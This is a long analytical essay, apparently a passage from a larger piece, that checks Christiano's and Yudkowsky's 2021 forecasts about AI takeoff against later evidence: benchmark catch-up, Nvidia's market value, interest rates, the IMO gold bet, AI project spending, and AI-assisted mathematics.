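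The leading models stayed close after that. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5, which had appeared a month earlier. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

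OpenAI's first reasoning models gave it a lead of only a few months, which is evidence against the fear that one company will find a method and leave everyone else far behind. Models without reasoning training also kept improving during those months. GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model of this kind, passed o1-mini's score in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini's release.

How closely a rival seems to have caught up depends on the test. Nobody can score above 100 percent on the AIME, so every developer that keeps improving will end up close to the leader. R1 matched o1 on the AIME but was 3 points behind on Epoch's index. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that gaps always close on a measure with a maximum, even if the leader's spending grows much faster than everyone else's. On some measures without a maximum, such as the longest task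 a model can complete, the gap can keep growing. They note that cheaper open models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year, but whether this counts as catching up depends on which kind of measure matters to the user.

### Secret methods and how fast they spread

Companies could also stay ahead by training more efficiently than their rivals. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such advantages in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on a broad exam to the amount of computation used to train it, its release period and its developer. They attributed the remaining differences in scores to the individual models.

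In their results, ten times as much computation would raise a typical model's score from 50 percent to 69 percent, after adjusting for lucky guesses. Methods shared across the field cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. The developer's identity explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences between models, so some companies seem to know things that others don't.

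These advantages did little to raise the best models' scores. The best early model in the data, Meta's Llama 2, scored 30 percent, and the best late one, GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent after training on about 5,000 times as much computation. The added computation was more than enough to explain the whole improvement. By the same estimates, using OpenAI's methods instead of Meta's was equivalent to only about doubling the computation, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

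Private knowledge made more difference to small models. Microsoft appeared to use computation about 60 times as efficiently as minor developers. Part of this gap may arise because a small model that learns from a larger one's output looks efficient if the estimate leaves out the computation used to train the larger one. Efficiency also varied about 40-fold between models from the same company, which suggests that developers often don't know in advance what will work.

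Nobody outside the companies knows how much computation o1 and nine similar models use while answering, so the study leaves them out, which is an important gap in its evidence on reasoning. When the researchers added them as a check, computation explained less of the progress at the frontier, but still more than any other factor. Many of the figures for the largest models are also estimates made outside the companies. Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

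Companies still withhold information from rivals. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Globaia reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Release dates can show only how quickly rivals match a public model. A company that kept its best system private for six months could have a much longer lead than Epoch's index suggests.

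## Nvidia, interest rates and whether investors saw AI coming

Laboratories have to find better methods, while investors have to guess which companies will profit from them. Either group can do well while the other does badly. The companies that made their language models too large may still have had fair share prices, because few outsiders knew about the error. In 2012 the opposite happened, when researchers were setting records with Nvidia's graphics chips and investors still treated the company as a supplier of parts for video games.

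Share prices are therefore only indirect evidence about how well laboratories search. They are more direct evidence about the third premise of Christiano's continuity argument, which is that many people will see very powerful AI coming and spend heavily on it.

### Telling a mistake from a surprise

Yudkowsky's examples of late market reactions were Evergrande, Covid-19 and the mortgages behind the 2008 crisis. Even a fair price can fall suddenly, so showing that the market made a mistake requires finding information that was public before the price moved.

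Covid-19 comes close to passing this test. The World Health Organization declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, but the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, kept rising until it reached a record on February 19. It then fell by a third in less than five weeks. By August it had set a new record, so anyone who sold in February and still hadn't bought back in by autumn gained nothing. To profit from the mistake, an investor had to foresee the crash and buy again before the recovery.

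An essay that reported no news may have moved share prices in February 2026. Its publisher, Citrini, imagined a memo from June 2028 in which AI had replaced office workers and consumer spending had collapsed. David Beckworth, the host of Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recalled that the stock market fell as the essay spread, though he called the connection alleged. Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. It can also support Yudkowsky, since investors who had already thought about the possibility would have had little reason to sell.

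A much larger move in November 2026 is also consistent with a fair price reacting to news. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports about his private life. Hong (2026) reports in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that when the board took him back on November 23, the company's value rose from about $3 trillion to about $4 trillion in a day. Six days earlier, the chairman had told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Suppose traders then gave his return a 20 percent chance, and thought the company was worth $4 trillion with him and $2.75 trillion without him. A fair price would have been $3 trillion (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2.75). The jump therefore does not show that the earlier price was wrong, though one may doubt that any manager is worth over a trillion dollars.

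### What investors could have known about Nvidia

Nvidia's chips trained AlexNet and most of the important AI models that followed, so its market value over time roughly shows what investors expected from AI.

| Date | Approximate value | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2012 | $8 billion | AlexNet won its contest |
| Mid-September 2021 | $550 billion | Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the shares |
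| May 25, 2023 | $940 billion | Nvidia had forecast a leap in sales |
| January 24, 2025 | $3.5 trillion | Last trading day before the fall over DeepSeek |
| January 27, 2025 | $2.9 trillion | Shares fell 17 percent in one day |
| November 23, 2026 | $4 trillion | Huang returned |

Nvidia's value grew roughly 500-fold in 14 years, from $8 billion in 2012 to $4 trillion in 2026. An investor who wanted a return of 10 percent a year would have paid about $1 trillion in 2012 for a company certain to be worth $4 trillion 14 years later. At $8 billion, a chance of about one in 130 that Nvidia would reach that value was enough to justify buying the shares, even if they would be worthless otherwise.

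A careful reader of the AlexNet paper could have put the chance higher than that. The network was trained on two Nvidia cards, its makers expected larger networks to do better, and Nvidia's programming language CUDA already had a following among researchers. A 1 in 50 chance would have made the shares worth more than twice their price. But an investor also had to believe that neural networks would spread far beyond photographs, and that no rival would make a better chip for them. Very few companies grow 500-fold, so skepticism was reasonable. There is a good case that the market was wrong, but it relies on a difference between two very small probabilities, which nobody can measure well even in hindsight.

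By the same calculation, a buyer in September 2021, when Nvidia was worth $550 billion, needed almost a one-in-four chance that it would reach $4 trillion by late 2026. GPT-3 had been out for more than a year, and OpenAI had published its finding that larger models keep improving. Investors had evidently noticed something, although many were also paying for Nvidia's sales to gamers and cryptocurrency miners. The later sevenfold rise means either that investors were too cautious or that they judged the odds correctly and the favorable outcome happened.

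In May 2023, Nvidia forecast $11 billion in sales for the next quarter, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. Its value rose by about 25 percent the next day. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had been public for almost six months, so anyone could have guessed that AI companies would want more chips. Many investors did, and had already raised Nvidia's value by about 80 percent since ChatGPT's release. But they didn't know the size of the orders, which only Nvidia and its customers knew.

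The fall of January 2025 looks more like a late reaction. DeepSeek released R1, its cheap reasoning model, on January 20, and four full trading days passed before traders cut Nvidia's value by about $590 billion on January 27. They also seem to have overreacted, because Nvidia was back at its earlier value by June. Cheaper training reduces the number of chips each model needs, but it can also lead people to build and use more models. Four days is a long delay for a heavily traded share, but very short compared with the two years that laboratories took to correct the balance between model size and training text.

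Analysts were still underestimating Nvidia in 2026. In August the company forecast revenue growth of 70 percent for its next financial year, while analysts had expected 45 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). The forecast implies 17 percent more revenue than analysts had expected, but the shares rose by only about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors had either expected part of the good news or doubted that such growth would last.

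In early October, Nvidia's market value was close to $6 trillion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) describes its valuation as near a multi-year low despite the record share price. This usually means that profits have grown faster than the price, the opposite of what happens in a speculative bubble. Jadeja's *Jensen Huang Testifies Before Congress With NVIDIA Down 31% in a Month* (2026) reports that after the scandal, Nvidia's shares were 31 percent lower on December 1 than a month earlier, even after the rally on Huang's return.

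### Christiano's bet against Nvidia's lead

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano thought Nvidia's shares might do well in a general AI boom but would fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He estimated that Nvidia was selling graphics chips at about ten times their cost. He expected Google and others to catch up, which would reduce the markup and make computing cheaper.

Christiano had already lost this bet once. Over the previous year he had put the money he would have invested in Nvidia into other semiconductor companies, which rose by 50 percent while Nvidia rose by 70 percent. The loss made him like the bet more for the following year. Yudkowsky made no prediction but said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. When Yudkowsky asked for a company to compare with Nvidia, Christiano suggested TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, but noted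 that it was not very exposed to AI.

The prediction held up for a year. Technology shares slumped, and by September 2022 Nvidia had lost about 40 percent of its value and TSMC about a third. But the prediction failed badly over a longer period. Between September 2021 and just before the DeepSeek fall, Nvidia's value rose more than sixfold and TSMC's less than twofold.

The markup also grew. In mid-2021 Nvidia kept about 65 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to make its products, so on average it charged 2.9 times their cost. In the financial year ending January 2025 it kept 75 cents and charged four times their cost. These averages cover everything Nvidia sells, and the markup on its best AI chips was probably higher in both years.

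Google, Amazon and some start-ups did become competitors, as Christiano expected. But programmers had spent years writing software for Nvidia's CUDA, and each new programmer had a reason to learn the system everyone else used, as with Craigslist. Demand for chips also grew faster than anyone could build factories, so customers bought from both Nvidia and its rivals.

The mistake is evidence against Christiano's confidence that a well-funded industry quickly takes any large gains available, but much weaker evidence against his view of AI progress. Nvidia kept its customers by releasing a somewhat better chip every year or two, which is the kind of steady improvement he expects, and its high prices mainly affected who received the profits.

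### What expected growth does to interest rates

Nvidia's share price reflects one company's prospects, while interest rates depend on what people expect for the whole economy, including the possibility that AI destroys it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation).

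People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and would rather borrow and start enjoying the money. People who expect to be dead soon have no reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more. The standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + smoothing × expected growth

Impatience covers the preference for having things now and the yearly chance of death. Smoothing measures how much people dislike having far more to spend in one year than in another. In Chow and colleagues' main example, impatience is 1 percent and smoothing is 1.

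- With growth of 2 percent, the rate is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 percent.
- With growth of 10 percent, it is 1 + 1 × 10 = 11 percent.

If smoothing were 2, the rates would be 5 and 21 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which many forecasters associate with very powerful AI, implies a rate of 31 percent even with the lower smoothing value. Actual real rates in their data never exceeded 5 percent. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds averaged 0.7 percent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent, so lenders accepted a guaranteed loss after inflation.

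Chow and his co-authors conclude that either very powerful AI is probably decades away or the market is badly wrong. They estimate that if the market is wrong, investors could make at least $1 trillion in the American government bond market alone.

They acknowledge that uncertainty complicates the formula. This uncertainty matters a lot for long bonds. Suppose growth will either stay at 2 percent or jump immediately to 10 percent and remain there. A promise of $1 in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today in the slow case and 4 cents in the fast one. If the fast case has a 20 percent chance, the promise is worth 33 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of 3.7 percent.

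| Chance of 10 percent growth | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Certain | 11.0% | 11.0% |

A one-in-five chance of an economic revolution therefore adds less than a percentage point to the 30-year rate. A one-in-five chance of extinction would add almost the same amount, because the promise would then be worth nothing instead of 4 cents. Low rates are strong evidence that investors are not confident that a transformation is coming, but only weak evidence that investors have ruled one out.

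At the end of March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent. Halperin called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but well within the normal range, and nothing like what it would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe. The rate had risen by 1.15 points since the end of 2022. If the whole rise came from a new belief in the fast case above, it would imply that investors gave that case about a one in three chance, or about 9 percent if only a quarter of the rise did.

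Nobody knows the right fraction. Halperin thinks the increase in interest rates since the pandemic probably came mostly from central banks fighting inflation. He says technology companies' borrowing to build data centers, such as Meta's bond of about $27 billion, is probably also pushing rates up. Such borrowing raises rates even if AI turns out to be only moderately useful.

Betting against long-term bonds in 2022 has been profitable so far, because a rise of 1.15 percentage points in interest rates makes a single payment due in 30 years worth about 29 percent less. The bet made money whether or not AI caused the rise, so it is poor evidence that the winner understood AI.

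The argument also does little to settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he mainly expected ordinary growth followed by everyone's sudden death, while Christiano expects growth to speed up first. An investor who thought either outcome was near would save less, so interest rates should rise in both cases. Rates can therefore be some evidence of when investors expect a transformation, but very little evidence of how smooth it will be.

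### Reasons to doubt the interest-rate argument

Investors who expect a catastrophe will find it unusually hard to profit from that belief. A bet against bonds makes money only if other investors become worried before the catastrophe, while everyone can still trade. In Yudkowsky's terms, a market that ignored the risk of extinction could be nearly inexploitable. A reader of the original forum post added that people who fear disaster may plan for the cases in which they survive, because their savings and debts matter only then.

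Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, so its link with interest rates is less direct than the formula implies. If only a few people became rich, for example, everyone else would have good reason to keep saving. Chow and his co-authors reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, and that 30 percent growth could hardly happen without benefiting most of the economy.

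A newer model reaches the opposite conclusion from theirs. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes an economy in which AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. If that model is right, rates can be low even when investors expect enormous growth.

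### Bond yields when new models appear

One can ask whether interest rates move when AI news arrives, instead of whether they are high or low. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied the yields on American government bonds, meaning the interest rates buyers earn at current prices. The original version covered models released in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released models.

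Long-term yields fell around these dates, in some cases by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was luck, the two economists repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates produced a change this extreme about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bonds. With a 30-day window the figure was 13 percent, which is not convincing.

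The economists then divided the releases by how forecasts changed around each date on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The volunteers had moved their forecast for general AI closer around the dates of 17 releases and further away around the dates of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. The result held when the economists left out any single date, and when they allowed for economic surprises, market volatility and the mood of the news.

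So bond investors appear to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what the simple theory predicts. Read literally, with smoothing set at 2, the formula implies that the average release lowered expected annual growth in people's spending by 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, investors may have lowered the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome, whether extinction or limitless wealth, by 0.098 points. It is hard to see why good news about AI would do either.

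Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, are among those who doubt that lower yields mean investors expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations for falling yields. AI could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. It could also enrich people who save most of their income, or move wealth toward shareholders and leave the typical buyer of safe bonds with worse financial prospects. In each case, yields could fall even if investors expected faster growth.

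The type of release may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up by the economist Dan Björkegren, treats the fall in yields as a puzzle. Andrews and Farboodi report his finding that yields fall when companies release models that only they can run, and rise when they release models that anyone can download.

One reason for caution is that yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 days before a release. Some outsiders do test models early, but the early fall could also have another cause. A second reason is that Nvidia's shares showed no clear response to the same releases, although Nvidia would seem to have more to gain from AI progress than the American government does. The study also covers only 30 dates, many of them close together. It gives good grounds to think that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it does not show whether they have priced it correctly.

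### Judging the investors who won

If markets underestimated AI, people who understood it better should have made money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known example. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and then started an investment fund of the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025, compared with about 6 percent for the S&P 500. By then it managed more than $1.5 billion.

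His case is stronger than most because he published his forecast before he invested, but six months is a short record. Suppose the returns of a fund holding only a few AI companies typically vary by about 50 percentage points over a year, or about 35 points over half a year. A manager with no skill would then beat the index by 41 points or more about one time in eight. If 40 such funds existed, about five would do this by luck, and those five would be the ones newspapers covered.

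The S&P 500 is also an easy benchmark for such a fund. When most AI companies are rising, anyone who holds only AI companies will beat the index, even if they choose badly among them. Christiano made a large profit on AI in the year before the exchange, but he would have done better if he had kept his money in Nvidia. A fairer test would compare each fund with a simple mix of AI shares over several years, including a slump such as the one in 2022.

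Believing in AI was not enough to make an investor rich. SoftBank, a Japanese company whose founder has long predicted superintelligence, once owned nearly 5 percent of Nvidia. It sold the whole stake in early 2019 for less than $4 billion. At Nvidia's value in November 2026, the stake would have been worth almost $200 billion. Looking only at believers who kept their shares would greatly exaggerate how easy it was to profit.

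### A trillion dollars within ten years

In the discussion after the 2021 exchange, a commenter defended Christiano by pointing out that no start-up had ever become worth a trillion dollars in less than a decade. The commenter reasoned that a project able to rival the rest of the world would have to be worth trillions.

OpenAI nearly broke the pattern. Its founders announced it in December 2015, and a sale of employees' shares in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion. In February 2026, two months after its tenth anniversary, investors valued it at $730 billion, not counting the $110 billion they were investing.

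Anthropic has more time, until 2031, because former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Its investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. Its valuation then needed to grow only 2.6-fold in about five years, and Halperin noted that its revenue had been growing tenfold a year.

These prices are less trustworthy than Nvidia's. A private company's value is based on what a few buyers pay for a small stake, and skeptics cannot easily bet against it, just as they could not with Color Labs.

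Even so, the 2021 remark is a weak guide to the future now that a young company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster than an investor would have expected from the record of earlier start-ups. But both sold products for years while their value rose through widely reported funding rounds, and rivals could see how much money there was to be made. Christiano can reasonably cite this as the early, visible and heavily funded progress he expected, although it happened faster than the commenter's rule of thumb would have suggested.

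## The 2021 forecasts and how they turned out

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would resolve before AI transformed or destroyed the world. Christiano offered to bet on almost any number, from test scores to the size of industries. Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying that he knew little about the period before then and that on ordinary questions he would follow the same trend lines as any good forecaster. They agreed on one formal bet, about a mathematics contest, but their chats also contain looser forecasts that we can now check.

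Even a surprising event helps us choose between the two men only if they gave it different probabilities. If one had given it 60 percent and the other 20 percent, it would count three to one in favor of the first.

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Under 8% | Over 16% |
| AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | Under 4% | No figure |
| One AI project costs more than $50 billion | Expected it | Would be mildly surprised |
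| AI gradually automates AI research | Expected it | Doubted it |
| AI passes through the human range faster each time | Mostly agreed | Expected it |
| AI raises world growth to 10% in a year | Very likely | Hard to see how |
| AI passes a strict Turing test in an ordinary economy | No | No |

In the Turing test, judges try to tell an AI from a person by talking to both. The strict version that Christiano and colleagues discussed uses clever judges who try hard and learn from experience. If a model passed it today, both men would have been wrong.

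Profitable AI products are not evidence against Yudkowsky's view either. In the first chat, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published later that year, he thought that within ten years people might see self-driving cars, much better coding tools and a $100 billion industry in AI companions.

### The Olympiad wager

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which the world's best high school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky's estimate was double that. Christiano started at 4 percent, then raised his estimate after looking through ten past contests and finding that solving four problems was sometimes enough for gold.

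*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the final terms. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold under the normal time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved the first five IMO problems, for 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a roundup of reactions, describes both as general language models that worked without outside tools. Contest officials graded Google's answers, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. Prediction market prices had implied that gold was unlikely. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had forecast in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would solve only 30 percent of the MATH benchmark, a much easier set of problems.

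Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem. His forecast came closer to failing in 2024, when Google's specialized systems solved problem 6. Under his rule, however, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year, because it was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was algebra. Google's systems did not solve problem 3.

The betting site Manifold ran a market on the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Its terms required only a credible public announcement about an AI built before July 15, 2025. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor that December, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. Another commenter admitted they had lost track of what the underlying disagreement was.

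### How much the wager proves

Yudkowsky gave the event about twice the chance that Christiano did, so winning earns him a factor of two:

16% / 8% = 2

A reader who had considered Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views equally likely should now favor Yudkowsky's by two to one. A reader who had given Yudkowsky's view a 20 percent chance should raise it to 33 percent. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only 1.1, because he had given that outcome a 92 percent chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent. It would take about eight results like that to offset one gold.

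Even a factor of two is probably too generous. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds by much less. He would have preferred a larger set of bets. Five independent wins, each justifying a factor of two, would together justify a factor of 32, which would be hard to dismiss.

Christiano also said in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on somebody deciding to try hard than on steady growth in model size. But he did not think it would be much evidence about crowded fields, since few people had worked on proving theorems by computer.

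But the winning models came from the most crowded field in AI. As in Go, methods from a large field suddenly improved results in a small one, and this time two companies succeeded within days of each other.

The size of the improvement is also unclear. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, those five all rated 25 or lower, and the sixth rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad.

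Epoch AI thinks the real advance was reliability, since each model could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved. Christiano had worried in 2022 that a lucky set of problems might decide the wager. Luck helped, but its effect was limited because an easy contest also has a higher threshold for gold.

### Fifty billion dollars for one project

Christiano expected very powerful AI to be a gigantic project. Yudkowsky said that spending on particular projects would begin to be weak evidence for Christiano's view once it passed $50 billion, and that at $10 trillion the evidence might favor Christiano by twenty to one.

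Whether anyone has passed $50 billion depends on what counts as a project.

| What one counts | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Three months' use of the largest AI data center to train one model | $2.4 billion |
| The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 | $47 billion |
| OpenAI's February 2026 funding round | $110 billion |
| OpenAI's planned Stargate data centers | $500 billion |

Stargate plans to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of data centers, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The largest operating data center is Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates its capacity at 946 megawatts, which would cost about $47 billion at Stargate's cost per gigawatt. The first row is based on equipment lasting five years and excludes electricity and salaries.

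By this estimate, training a single model still costs far less than Yudkowsky's threshold. But he had compared AI projects to one of TSMC's chip factories, and a data center is a closer match for a factory than a training run is. The largest data center is about at the threshold, and OpenAI as a whole is well past it. This counts somewhat in Christiano's favor, though Yudkowsky had called it only weak evidence.

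Christiano made a separate forecast about total industry spending. In 2021 he thought the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions. Yudkowsky called this future "pretty darn prohibited" on his view. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors to expect about $650 billion of spending on buildings and equipment that year, most of it for AI. Although buildings and equipment are not research, an industry spending at that rate is much closer to what Christiano described.

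He had added that his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. The increase has been fast, but it has taken several years.

Christiano was too cautious about sales. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding system, might quickly earn up to $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually, reaching about $320 million after five years. Anthropic's total revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. Christiano and Yudkowsky had considered a bet that Christiano would win if coding revenue rose smoothly and Yudkowsky would win if it jumped. Anthropic's growth suggests that Christiano was right to expect a smooth curve.

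### Larger models or a new design

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what GPT-3 lacked. Yudkowsky predicted that a successor that could convince someone it was intelligent in an hour's conversation would have at least one major design change. Christiano thought larger models would be enough, perhaps with a change in what training rewarded.

Christiano's guess was closer. Recent models whose designs are public, such as DeepSeek's, are still Transformers, and the main addition has been training that rewards right answers. Many of them are also mixture-of-experts models, but Yudkowsky was inclined to call that a small change. The leading American companies keep their designs secret, so they may have made a larger change.

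### AI doing AI research

Christiano expected AI to automate AI research gradually, before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would come only after the end of the world, and so would never happen. He did not want to be definite before he understood what Christiano meant, but he could easily imagine a company building a powerful prototype without having used earlier versions to automate much of its research.

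In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its AI system Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. AI does not yet do all of the research, so Yudkowsky's literal claim is still open. But partial automation has arrived before any takeover, as Christiano expected.

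The change is harder to call gradual, because a share that rises from 1 to 26 percent in six months doubles about every five and a half weeks. A government that began writing rules in February would have been regulating a very different situation by August.

However, this share can rise suddenly even if the models improve steadily. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, and a model can lead every task below a certain difficulty. If one improvement takes it from the easiest 1 percent of tasks to the easiest 26 percent, a second improvement of the same size would take it to 85 percent, because most tasks lie near the middle of the curve.

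The share also doesn't measure the speed of research, which mattered more to Christiano. He described a point at which AI makes people and AI together twice as good at making further progress, after which the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If all of Claude's 26 percent were added to what people would have led anyway, it would raise the total by about 35 percent (1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35). That is well short of a doubling, though it leaves out how much Claude speeds up the work that people still lead.

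One of Christiano's related forecasts now looks doubtful. He did not expect AI systems to run 2020-style AI experiments without human help until world output was doubling within four years. If Claude can lead a quarter of Anthropic's current research, even under supervision, it can probably run 2020-style experiments without help. Yet the world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate. Christiano did allow that such systems might appear at the start of the four-year doubling, so he could still be right if one is just beginning.

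### From school contests to famous open problems

Yudkowsky's clearest general forecast was that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best people at it, as he thought had happened from chess to Go. Christiano agreed that this would probably take years rather than decades, but he expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He offered to forecast how long AI would take to go from the level of an average high school student to that of an Olympiad medalist, so mathematics is a fair test.

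| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google's systems score 28 of 42 at the Olympiad |
| July 2025 | Google's and OpenAI's models score 35 |
| July 2026 | Two Chinese companies announce perfect scores of 42 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes prize problem |
| November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI |

The Olympiad scores rose by seven points each year, but the systems may not have improved as evenly. Programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in a blog post that in 2024 people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and Google's systems took up to three days on some of them. He considers the 2025 result much more impressive for that reason. The perfect scores of 2026 also don't show how much better the models had become, since the maximum is 42.

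After the 2025 contest, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not," in a comment that Willison quotes. Litt pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, but he allowed that AI might overcome the obstacles soon. The proof came 16 months later. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a large reward does not guarantee an early discovery.

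The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found an answer in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that speeds can become infinite, even when the outside force pushing the fluid is smooth.

Wei's own yardstick gives a rough idea of how sudden this was. He measured progress by how long the best people need for a typical problem:

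- a tenth of a minute for grade-school word problems
- 1 minute for MATH
- 10 minutes for the AIME
- 100 minutes for the Olympiad

OpenAI's models went from strong results on the AIME to Olympiad gold in about ten months. If the length of the problems AI could solve kept growing tenfold every ten months, it would have reached about 42 hours by September 2026. The best mathematicians had failed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem for decades.

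Part of that difference came from using so many agents at once. Together they worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work by one person. A company can buy more agents without making any of them smarter, so the result overstates how much a single model had improved.

Even so, AI went from winning an Olympiad silver medal to solving a famous unsolved problem in 26 months, while Go programs took about four years to go from strong amateur play to beating Lee Sedol. The comparison is loose, but it favors Yudkowsky. Christiano correctly predicted that it would take years instead of decades, but if he expected slow progress through the human range in mathematics, he was wrong about that.

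The Navier–Stokes work also shows how close rivals were. On November 20, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the breakdown can happen with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

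The two sides dispute the credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

If Buckmaster is right, another team was already close and OpenAI's lead was small. If OpenAI is right, its agents found the method independently, but a rival team still published a related and in one respect stronger result within three months. Both accounts fit Christiano's expectation that several well-funded groups will reach a large advance at about the same time, though we can't tell from either how much warning anyone outside those groups had.

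### Economic growth and a takeover within three years

So far these advances have not transformed the world economy. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky found that hard to imagine without major political changes, and said that if AI did cause such growth, it would look like the beginning of what Christiano forecast. World output has not yet grown that fast. Christiano's main test, whether world output will double in four years before it doubles in one, is still unresolved.

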